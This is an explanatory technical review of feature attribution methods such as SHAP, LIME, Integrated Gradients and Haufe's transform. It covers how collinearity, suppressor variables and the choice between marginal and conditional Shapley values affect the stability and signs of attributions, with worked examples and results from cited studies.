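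Weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight towards zero during training, reduces the risk. When two features are identical, the difference between their weights has no effect on the predictions, so weight decay can shrink that difference without making the predictions worse. Given enough training, the two weights become equal, and both have the sign of their joint effect.

The same argument applies to the first layer of a neural network. Each unit in that layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs, so if two inputs are identical, their weights into that unit always get the same gradient. Without weight decay, the difference between the two weights therefore stays at its random starting value. The output's slopes for the two inputs then differ by a mixture of these starting differences, in proportions that the later layers determine.

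### Why no ranking can be stable

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that collinearity rules out a fully satisfactory ranking of features. They ask for three properties. A faithful ranking puts the feature with the larger attribution first, a stable one is the same for every trained model, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of attributions.)

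The proof uses two collinear features, A and B, and two trained models. The first model gives A the larger attribution, and the second gives B the larger one. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say A. If the ranking is stable, it also puts A first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put B first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof assumes only that two such models exist, and the example of the two debt columns shows how easily training can produce them.

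The theorem concerns how features rank, not the signs of their attributions. Its attributions are never negative because they measure each feature's overall importance, for instance by its average absolute SHAP value. All the flip rates in the paper also describe changes in which of two features ranks higher.

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a well-known breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, using XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees. The order of importance of "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of .98, flipped 48% of the time. Mean area and mean concave points are also highly correlated (.82), but their order flipped only 2% of the time because their importance clearly differs. Frequent flips therefore require similar importance as well as collinearity. In a loan dataset with three correlated pairs of features,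 none of the pairs was unstable.

On the breast cancer data, 87% of all feature pairs had a flip rate above 10% with neural networks, compared with 37% with XGBoost. Some of the neural networks' flips could have come from random sampling in KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method for estimating SHAP values. To check, Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed network, and only 11% of pairs exceeded the 10% threshold. More sampling reduced this to 4%, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks. But sampling noise can still matter. The 2026 paper *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested several datasets and models and found that even the top-ranked feature can change when SHAP is run again on the same model and case.

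Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10%. In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated income features, the main reason given for a rejection depended on which of 25 models the bank used for 43% of rejected applicants.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness in each pool: the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally led to the least overlap between the networks' most important features. The example of the two debt columns suggests a reason, since the order of the data doesn't affect the difference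 between the two columns' weights. On image data, the three sources of randomness had more similar effects.

Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which trains many models and averages each feature's importance across them. Interchangeable features then come out roughly equal, and the analyst reports a tie instead of an arbitrary order. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. Real data can require many more models. For the worst pair in the breast cancer data, the flip rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It was zero with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so it may have compared the same average with itself. Under the paper's formula, reducing this pair's flip rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

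DASH averages absolute values, so it cannot show whether a feature's sign is stable. Averaging the signed attributions instead would show what training tends to produce, but an overseer usually has to judge one particular model. With two identical features and a starting standard deviation of 0.5, the average of each weight over 25 runs would almost certainly be positive, yet the model the overseer is judging may have a weight of −0.2.

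### Signs in equally accurate models

Measuring how often signs change between models requires some care, because the usual measure also counts something else. Krishna and colleagues defined it in their 2022 study of disagreement. Analysts take the $k$ features with the largest attributions in each of two explanations, and calculate

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\text{shared features}}{k}, \qquad \text{sign agreement} = \frac{\text{shared features with the same sign}}{k}.$$

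If two explanations share only two of their top five features, and each shared feature has the same sign in both, their sign agreement is 0.4 even though no signs conflict. Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement gives the fraction of shared features whose signs match, which here is 1.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, used the same kind of measure to compare networks that differed only in their starting weights. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a set of news articles, and kept those whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. The networks' outputs were nearly indistinguishable, but their explanations often differed widely.

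For the news articles and a dataset of dry beans, disagreement was noticeably greater when matching signs were required, so some of the shared top features must have had opposite signs. But the two measures were almost identical on the breast cancer data and a set of radar signals, which means that when two networks shared a top feature, they nearly always gave it the same sign. Caraker and colleagues found that most pairs of features had unstable rankings in neural networks on the same breast cancer dataset. The two studies used different networks, but together they suggest that the order of features can vary greatly while the signs of the most important ones hardly change.

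That result covers only features that were among the top eight of 30 in both networks. Signs are probably less stable for lower-ranked features, because their attributions are closer to zero and a small change can reverse the sign.

*Five‐Year Changes in Nurses’ Compassion Competence and Associated Factors*, from October 2026, computed SHAP values for 500 models trained on different parts of the data. It recorded how often each feature was among the five most important and, separately, how often its direction matched its direction in the full-sample model. It defined direction as the sign of the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, and treated correlations smaller than .10 as showing no consistent direction.

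*Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) compared explanations across years of field trials. For 2024, importance-weighted sign agreement was .831 for main effects but only .549 for interactions between genotype and environment, which suggests that the signs of interactions may be much less stable than those of main effects. The signs came from regression coefficients, and the data differed from year to year, so these figures don't measure the effect of retraining on the same data.

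*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes a stricter standard: analysts should call an attribution positive only if it is positive in every model that performs nearly as well as the best. Neither debt column's sign would meet this standard, because weights of 3 and −2 predict exactly as well as two weights of 0.5. But training from small starting weights would almost never produce 3 and −2, so the standard covers many models that the bank would never obtain.

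Sign changes between cases are different from sign changes between training runs or methods. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that income had its usual sign in only 53% of a credit model's cases, which the paper compares to a coin flip. It attributes part of this to an interaction in which income raises the predicted risk when the loan is large and lowers it otherwise. But above-average and below-average earners also get opposite signs in the bank's linear income model, so a figure near 50% is no evidence that a model's response to income is unstable.

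### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on the same models and predictions. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of .95 and a sign agreement of .92, so about 97% of the shared top features had matching signs (.92/.95). Agreement was much lower for text.

All such scores depend on $k$. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, note that agreement on the most important words generally rises as $k$ approaches the length of the sentence. For one dataset on criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average. If $k$ includes every feature, feature agreement is always 1 and sign agreement depends only on whether the signs match.

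Two medical studies that looked at direction separately from importance found very different levels of agreement between methods. In 2025, *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults* applied LIME and SHAP to models that distinguish healthy older people from those with Alzheimer's disease or milder problems. The methods largely agreed on which features mattered, but they agreed on direction for only about half of them. In 2026, *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations* compared SHAP with partial dependence, which sets a feature to a series of values and records the average prediction at each one. In a model of joint replacement surgery, the directions matched for 18 of 20 features, and the other two had little importance.

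The second study used both partial dependence and SHAP to measure whether predictions rise with a feature. For SHAP, it took the direction from the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values across 5,000 patients. Comparing single bars instead can give much lower agreement even if both methods are correct. In the income model, the slope and the SHAP value have the same sign only for above-average earners, who make up about half of all applicants if incomes are symmetrically distributed. Agreement of one half could therefore mean either that one method is no better than chance or that the two methods measure different things.

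The main reply to the claim that disagreement discredits attribution methods is that the methods rest on different choices, such as what to compare the input with and how to treat a missing feature. Sarpong and Commey argue that it therefore usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods fill in missing features and divide up interactions, and shows that correlation between features can be enough to cause a disagreement. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (August 2026) likewise says there is no theoretical reason to expect agreement between SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy.

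The results of Krishna and colleagues fit this reply well. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair estimates the local direction and the second pair estimates a contribution relative to a baseline, so opposite signs can both be right, as they were for the bank applicant with a below-average income.

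The reply is convincing within its scope, but practitioners often don't know that the methods answer different questions. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to resolve the conflict. The reply also doesn't cover cases where two methods estimate the same quantity. If two ways of computing SHAP values treat missing features identically and still give opposite signs, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Nor does the reply apply to retraining, where a single method can give different signs because the models themselves differ.

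Agreement between methods is also only limited evidence. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares two versions of SHAP with LIME, treats agreement as a sign that an explanation doesn't depend on one technique, but not as proof that the relationship is correct or causal. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for sparse autoencoder features against the measured effects of interventions. In one part of the experiment, the importance rankings from Integrated Gradients, SHAP and a third method had correlations of .42 to .80 with one another but corresponded poorly to those effects. In the same part, attributions averaged over many cases were better at identifying important features once the researchers accounted for how active each feature was, while attributions for individual cases were better at predicting the direction of an effect.

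## Suppressor variables in explanations of neural networks

A sign that changes between training runs or methods gives an overseer some warning. But a suppressor can get the same minus sign in every accurate model, because predictions are worse without it. The sign still doesn't mean the feature is associated with bad outcomes. The earlier hiring example, in which an employer predicts job performance from applicants' test scores and hours of practice, is simple enough to work out in full.

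### The smallest case

Let $y$ be an applicant's job performance and $d$ the boost that practice gives to the test score, both measured from their averages and independent of each other. The employer knows the test score $x_1$ and the amount of practice $x_2$:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Subtracting practice ($x_2$) from the test score ($x_1$) gives $y$ exactly, so the best predictor is $x_1 - x_2$, with weights of 1 and −1. A neural network that learns the task well must produce nearly the same outputs, so its slopes will also be close to 1 and −1. Practice gets a weight as large in size as the test score's, although it cannot predict performance on its own.

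In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a different way to interpret such weights, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, summarise. The weights describe how to extract the prediction from the features. Haufe's transform describes the reverse, how strongly the prediction shows up in each feature. For a linear model with weights $w$ and output $\hat y$, it is

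$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}.$$

The numerator is the covariance of each feature with the model's output. If $V_y$ and $V_d$ are the variances of performance and practice, the calculation for the hiring model is

$$\begin{pmatrix} V_y + V_d & V_d \\ V_d & V_d \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} V_y \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is $y$ itself, so dividing by its variance turns the weights (1, −1) into (1, 0), which gives practice a score of zero.

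Haufe's transform removes the regression's adjustment for other features, which brings back the problems that adjustment was meant to solve. In a least-squares regression, the errors are uncorrelated with the features, so each feature has the same covariance with the predictions as with the outcome. The transformed signs are therefore the signs of the simple correlations. In the kidney-stone data, the transform would make the sign of the puncture method positive again, undoing the adjustment for stone size. The transform can also give a high score to a feature that the model ignores, if that feature is correlated with the output.

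### What each method gives the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a slightly more general case with two equally common classes, coded 1 and −1. The first feature is the class plus noise, and the second is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The classifier with the lowest possible error rate has weights in the proportion

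$$1 : -b, \qquad b = \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

Subtracting $b\,x_2$ removes the part of the first feature's noise that the second feature predicts. The suppressor's weight therefore has the opposite sign to the correlation between the noises and is zero only if that correlation is zero.

The table below gives the suppressor's score under each method for positive $c$, omitting a positive factor that depends on how the weights are scaled. For Integrated Gradients, Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared feature values, but applying the method's definition to a linear model gives the formula in the table.

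| Method | Suppressor's score | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; LIME fitted to feature values | $-b$ | Always negative |
| SHAP, missing features from the marginal distribution | $-b\,x_2$ | Negative if $x_2$ is above average, positive if below |
| Integrated Gradients | $-b\,(x_2 - x_2')$ | Negative if $x_2$ is above the baseline, positive if below |
| SHAP, missing features from the conditional distribution | $-\tfrac{b}{2}\,(x_2 - \mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1])$ | Negative if $x_2$ is higher than $x_1$ would suggest |
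| Permutation importance; setting the weight to zero | a multiple of $c^2 s_1^2$ | Always positive, without a direction |
| Haufe's transform; M-plots; FIRM | 0 | None |

Only the methods in the last row give the suppressor no importance. M-plots show the average output among cases that share a value of the feature, and FIRM measures how much that average varies. Applicants who practised a lot are, on average, no better or worse at the job than those who practised little, so the hiring model's average output is the same for both groups. These methods all use correlations in the data, whereas the gradient depends only on the model.

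The two versions of SHAP can give practice opposite signs for the same applicant. Suppose that performance and practice are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that an applicant has a score of 3 and practice of 1, both above average. The marginal version gives practice −1. The conditional version gives it +0.25, because a score of 3 suggests practice of 1.5 and the actual figure is lower. In both versions, the attributions for score and practice add up to the correct prediction of 2.

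Counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision, also involve the suppressor. If the employer hires everyone with a predicted performance above zero, the nearest point at which this applicant would no longer qualify has a test score of 2 and practice of 2. A reader could conclude from this explanation that applicants should practise less.

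Wilming and colleagues also consider Shapley values that divide up $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. When they compare models trained on different sets of features, the suppressor's value is negative because they fix the length of the weight vector, which makes the model with both features appear to explain less than the model with one. With ordinary least squares, $R^2$ cannot fall when analysts add a feature. In the hiring example with equal variances, $R^2$ rises from 0.5 to 1 when they add practice to a model that uses only the test score, and the Shapley value of practice is +0.25.

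A suppressor can even look like the most important feature. With a noise correlation of −0.8 and noise variances of 1 and 0.15, its weight is positive and about 2.1 times that of the informative feature. An overseer who looked only at the largest bars in an attribution chart would see a feature that has no association with the class ranked first.

### Benchmarks with known answers

The same problem had appeared before this derivation, in a 2022 benchmark that Wilming and colleagues built on. In its 8-by-8-pixel images, the signal that separated the two classes filled one patch in the upper left and one in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class covered the upper-left patch and another patch in the upper right. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper-right patch to subtract the distractor from the upper-left one.

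The researchers created 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and checked whether the attributions ranked pixels with signal above the others. On their scale, a random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. LIME and permutation importance had median scores of about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfect. SHAP did moderately well, and Haufe's transform scored close to 1.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to neural networks. They generated sets of 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which a model had to recognise T-shaped and L-shaped blocks against a background. There were four tasks:

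- In the linear task, a T appeared near one corner or an L near the opposite one.
- In the multiplicative task, the shape multiplied the background instead of adding to it.
- In the task with moving shapes, the T or L could be anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes were always present, and the class depended on whether they had the same or opposite brightness.

The backgrounds were random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape carries information about the noise inside the shape and can act as a suppressor. The study compared 16 explanation methods on a linear model and two kinds of neural network, using only models with at least 80% accuracy. It measured what share of the total importance fell on the shapes, and how far the importance would have to move to match them.

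Explanations were usually worse with smoothed noise than with plain noise. When the noise was smoothed, a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model, beat nearly all the explanation methods in the XOR task and the task with moving shapes. Yet both networks classified almost every image correctly in the XOR task with smoothed noise. The two kinds of network also sometimes had similar accuracy but very different explanation scores.

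Suppression may not account for the whole drop. In three of the four tasks, the researchers used a weaker signal with smoothed noise than with plain noise, because the models could reach the required accuracy with less signal. The edge detector also had an advantage in the task with moving shapes, which stood out clearly from the background.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used photographs to test whether attributions depend on what a network has learned. Networks were trained to distinguish 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal, though a network might still use it to correct the pixels underneath. The third had no watermarks.

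The networks in the first condition learned to use the clue. Their classification score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images with evenly distributed watermarks. But their attributions hardly differed from those of networks in the second condition. Across five attribution methods, the watermarked area had about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent, in both conditions. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a clue or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3%.

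If suppression had caused the high scores, networks trained with evenly distributed watermarks should have given the watermarks more importance than networks that had never seen any, but they gave them less. The researchers conclude that attributions mainly reflect how much a part of the image stands out. For two of the methods, reversing the colour scale so that dark pixels had high numbers lowered the watermark's importance instead of raising it, although the images looked the same. These results suggest that the 2022 benchmark and *XAI-TRIS* show what suppressors can do, but not how much they contribute to the error in ordinary image explanations.

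All three benchmarks took absolute values before scoring, so they measured only magnitude. An explanation with the wrong sign on every pixel of a T would have received a perfect score. In the watermark study, a network that has learned to associate watermarks with dogs should tend to give the watermark a positive attribution for "dog", while a network trained on evenly distributed watermarks should not. Signed attributions might therefore have separated the two groups better, but the study didn't test them.

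### Corrections for networks

Haufe's transform needs a single set of weights, but the slopes of a neural network vary from case to case. Gjølbye and colleagues show what this means for a suppressor in a small non-linear problem. Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ be independent normal variables with a mean of zero, and let the class be the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The model has three features:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

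The best model removes the noise $d$ from the first two features and multiplies the results, so its score is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. The slope of this score with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, so its sign can change from case to case even within one model. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same variance, the slope is positive in half of all cases and negative in the other half.

Their correction, PatternLocal, applies Haufe's idea to one case at a time:

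1. Fit a linear model around the case, as LIME does.
2. Use that linear model to compute an output for each case in the training data.
3. Give more weight to the training cases that are close to the case in question.
4. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with these outputs, divided by their variance.

In the example, the slopes of the three features are $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$. The suppressor's covariances with the features are $V_d$, $-V_d$ and $V_d$, so its covariance with the linear model's output is

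$$V_d\,\big(s_2 - s_1 + s_1 - s_2\big) = 0.$$

In a simulation with 2,500 cases, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave the suppressor substantial importance, and PatternLocal gave it almost none.

This derivation uses the covariances in the whole population, but step 3 changes them. Inside a small neighbourhood the features are almost uncorrelated, so the correction barely changes the original slopes. In the hiring example, if performance and practice are normal with variance 1, and the weights in step 3 follow a bell curve with standard deviation $h$, then the corrected score for practice is $-1/(1+h^2)$ times the corrected score for the test. This ratio is −0.1 at $h = 3$, −0.5 at $h = 1$, and −0.92 at $h = 0.3$. A neighbourhood wide enough to remove the suppressor may be too wide to describe one case in a strongly non-linear model.

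In tests on the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR task and mostly beat them in the task with moving shapes. When the moving shapes had smoothed noise, however, it did no better than edge detectors and sometimes did worse. It also located artificial lesions in brain scans better than LIME in the examples shown. Gjølbye and colleagues report physiologically plausible explanations for recordings of brain activity, where the right answer isn't known. The benchmark scores again used absolute values. The researchers also tuned every method's settings, including the neighbourhood, to match the known answers on separate images. This makes the comparison fair, but an overseer of a real model has no known answers to tune with. PatternLocal also needs training data that resemble the case and inputs that line up with one another, as in medical scans but often not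 in ordinary photographs.

In 2025, another group including Clark proposed a correction for additive models. According to *cc-Shapley*, it amounts to refitting each feature's curve to the target separately. In the hiring example, this makes the curve for practice flat. It also reduces the slope for the test score from 1 to 0.5 if performance and practice are normal with equal variances, because a raw score is a noisier guide to performance than one corrected for practice. The new curves describe how each feature is related to performance, but they no longer add up to the model's prediction, and they would be the same for any model trained on these data. Gjølbye and colleagues avoid fitting to the target because that would explain the task instead of the model.

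Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested five such transformations with 16 explanation methods on small *XAI-TRIS* images with smoothed noise. The three most successful transformations decorrelate all the pixels together while changing each as little as possible or keeping close to the original layout. They raised average explanation scores nearly to the level for plain noise. The improvement varied considerably between methods and models, and these scores also did not depend on the attributions' signs.

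In theory, however, none of those three removes the suppressor's weight in the two-feature case. Only partial regression does. It replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict, and it was among the least effective methods on the images. The hiring example shows why a weight of zero can mislead. With equal variances, the new test score is $x_1 - x_2$, which is exactly $y$, and the new practice feature is $x_2 - x_1/2$. The model needs only the new test score. But the subtraction now happens in preparing the data instead of in the model, and an applicant who reports more practice will still get a lower prediction. The new practice feature equals $(d - y)/2$, so it is negatively associated with performance even though its weight is zero.

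### Whether a suppressor is important

The corrections assume that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the target. Wilming and colleagues adopt this requirement as a tentative definition and argue that people who receive an explanation tend to assume such an association anyway. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one region of the brain and uses a sensor over a healthy region to remove noise. A doctor who sees both regions highlighted may conclude that the disease affects both, or may know that the second region is healthy and reject a model that works well.

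But the model does use the suppressor, and the minus sign correctly shows the direction of its effect. If an applicant's practice rises while the test score stays the same, the prediction falls. The suppressor therefore has a causal influence on the classifier's decision, although Wilming and colleagues call it an error to infer this from a counterfactual explanation. It has no causal influence on the true class.

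A definition based on prediction would also count the suppressor as important. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proposes that importance should at least reflect the predictive power a feature gives the model. In the hiring example with equal variances, replacing every applicant's practice with the average would make the model's squared errors as large as if it predicted average performance for everyone. The paper also argues that whether correlation distorts a measure of importance depends on the measure's purpose.

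The sign of a feature's weight can matter more to an overseer than the feature's association with the outcome. Suppose the employer switches to a new test on which practice doesn't help, so that $x_1 = y$. The old model then outputs $y - d$, which gives lower scores to applicants who practised more. The weights of (1, −1) would have revealed this risk, which the transformed scores of (1, 0) hide. The weights also show that applicants could improve their chances by underreporting their practice. If the overseer wants to know which features are associated with good performance, (1, 0) is the better answer.

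The requirement can also exclude features with a real effect. The beneficial fat in the earlier example protected health but was uncorrelated with it, so treating every unassociated feature as unimportant would discard the fat's correct sign along with the misleading ones.

Checking features one at a time also misses interactions, as *cc-Shapley* points out. The paper illustrates this with the product of two independent features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, but that example doesn't work. The product is 1 half of the time when the first feature is 1 and never when it is 0, so each feature does have an association with the target. The example works if the features are −1 or 1 instead:

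$$y = x_1 x_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_1] = x_1\,\mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0.$$

The target is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever the value of $x_1$, and the same holds for $x_2$, so neither feature alone is associated with the target. Together, however, they determine it completely. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both work well here, giving each feature half of the output.

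The XOR task in *XAI-TRIS* has the same structure. A pixel in the T is equally likely to be brighter or darker than the background in both classes, so by itself it provides no information about the class. Clark and colleagues still count it as important, because they also accept features associated with the target "by construction".

Accepting any feature that is associated with the target once the other features are known would fix the exclusion of $x_1$ in the product. But it would also readmit practice, since among applicants with the same test score, those who practised less perform better. Both features are informative only in combination with others, but $x_1$ helps to produce the target, whereas practice affects only the test score. Because the data alone may not reveal this causal difference, *cc-Shapley* adds causal knowledge to the calculation of Shapley values.

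## Shapley values when features are correlated

A Shapley value depends on the model's expected output when only some features are known, but most models run only on a complete set of inputs. Analysts therefore need a rule for filling in the missing values. If features are correlated, the choice of rule can change the sign of an attribution, as it did for practice in the hiring example.

Suppose a model estimates the cost of insuring people from their age and whether they hold a driving licence. Analysts can choose between three main rules:

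- The marginal rule draws missing features without regard to the known ones. If the analysts know only that a person has a licence, they draw ages from the whole population, including children.
- The conditional rule uses the correlations in the data. For a person with a licence, the analysts draw ages from licence holders only.
- The causal rule treats the known features as if someone had set them by intervention. Giving people licences wouldn't change their ages, so the analysts again draw ages from the whole population. But if they know the age and not the licence, they draw the licence from people of that age, because age affects who has one.

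Write $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing features. The expected output $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula is then one of the following:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \quad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \quad v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule, but to make the calculation practical they treated the features as independent, which amounts to using the marginal rule. A chart labelled "SHAP" can therefore show either kind of value. Many papers add to the confusion by calling marginal values "interventional".

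### Two correlated features

In a linear model $f = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with standardised, normally distributed features and correlation $r$ between them, a missing feature averages zero under the marginal rule. Under the conditional rule, a missing feature 2 averages $r x_1$ and a missing feature 1 averages $r x_2$.

| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
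| None | $0$ | $0$ |
| Feature 1 | $b_1x_1$ | $b_1x_1 + r\,b_2x_1$ |
| Feature 2 | $b_2x_2$ | $b_2x_2 + r\,b_1x_2$ |
| Both | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ |

The Shapley value of feature 2 is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Under the marginal rule it adds $b_2x_2$ both times. Under the conditional rule, the average is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(b_2x_2 + r\,b_1x_2\big) + \tfrac12\big(b_2x_2 - r\,b_2x_1\big) = b_2x_2 + \tfrac{r}{2}\big(b_1x_2 - b_2x_1\big).$$

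*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the same formula. In the earlier example of negative suppression, features 1 and 2 had coefficients of 0.594 and −0.256 and a correlation of 0.6. When $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the marginal value of feature 2 is −0.26, but its conditional value is −0.256 + 0.3 × (0.594 + 0.512), or +0.08.

Both halves of feature 2's conditional value are positive, although its weight is negative. When feature 2 comes first, its value of 1 raises the expected output because the feature has a positive correlation of .10 with the outcome. When it comes second, the analysts know that $x_1$ is 2, so they expect $x_2$ to be 1.2. The actual value of 1 is lower, which raises the output because the weight is negative. With these coefficients and this correlation, the two rules give feature 2 opposite signs in about 35% of cases.

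*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditional Shapley values for any number of normally distributed features in a linear model. Each Shapley value can depend on all the other features, so a feature's attribution can be positive for one person and negative for another even if both have the same value for that feature.

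### The case for marginal values

The conditional rule gives credit to features that the model does not use. If $b_2$ is zero, the marginal value of feature 2 is zero, but its conditional value is $\tfrac{r}{2}b_1x_2$, or +0.18 in the example above. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an extreme case in which two yes-or-no features always agree and the model outputs one of them. When both features are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average, and the conditional rule gives each feature 0.25.

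Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same thing with real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They used an American health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it in the explanation, it received nonzero conditional Shapley values, and the importance assigned to the other features fell.

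Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule by distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Only the entered numbers cause the output, and an analyst can change one without affecting the others. The missing entries should therefore keep their usual distribution regardless of the known entries. On this view, marginal Shapley values measure how the entries causally affect the model's output, and analysts can calculate them without knowing how the real features influence each other.

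Chen and colleagues tested the idea with a model that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed because, in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the score by exactly the feature's marginal value, as their own discussion implies. Janzing and colleagues also found marginal values more accurate in experiments, but they measured accuracy against weight × (value − mean), which is the marginal value in a linear model. These tests show that marginal values describe the effect of changing one input at a time, but not that this effect is what an overseer needs to know.

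The marginal rule's main weakness is that it feeds the model unrealistic inputs. In the insurance example, the model would have to estimate the cost of insuring a ten-year-old with a driving licence. Rozenfeld, who prefers marginal values, accepts this but considers it a practical problem that analysts can often reduce. Unrealistic inputs do little harm with a linear model, because its weights are the same for every input. But a neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and that behaviour can determine the sign of an attribution.

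Suppose again that two yes-or-no features always agree. A network correctly outputs 0 when both are absent and 1 when both are present, but it was never trained on the other two combinations. By chance, it outputs 3 when only feature 1 is present and 0 when only feature 2 is present. For a case with both features, the marginal values are +1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for feature 2, while the conditional values are +0.25 each. The minus sign correctly describes the network, since adding feature 2 to feature 1 lowers the output from 3 to 1. But no real case has feature 1 alone, so the sign doesn't show how the network behaves on real cases.

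A dishonest developer could exploit this. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) cites work showing that unrealistic inputs let people manipulate explanations and hide a model's biases.

### The case for conditional values

Chen and colleagues argue that marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data", and that the choice between them depends on the purpose. A rejected borrower wants to know about the bank's model, but a biologist who trains a model on gene activity usually wants to know about the genes.

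To test the biological case, the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional rule also gave credit to genes that Lasso had ignored. Marginal values also found more of the 40 when the researchers replaced Lasso with a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. The rankings used average magnitudes, so the experiment did not test whether either rule gets signs right.

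Michiels and colleagues compare two settings with the same simple model, which outputs the value of one feature and doesn't use another, correlated feature. In a court, the model predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record and doesn't use race. A convict who asks about racial bias should see that race contributed nothing, as the marginal rule shows. In a hospital, the model predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and doesn't use obesity. Michiels and colleagues argue that obesity should get some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and so the predicted risk.

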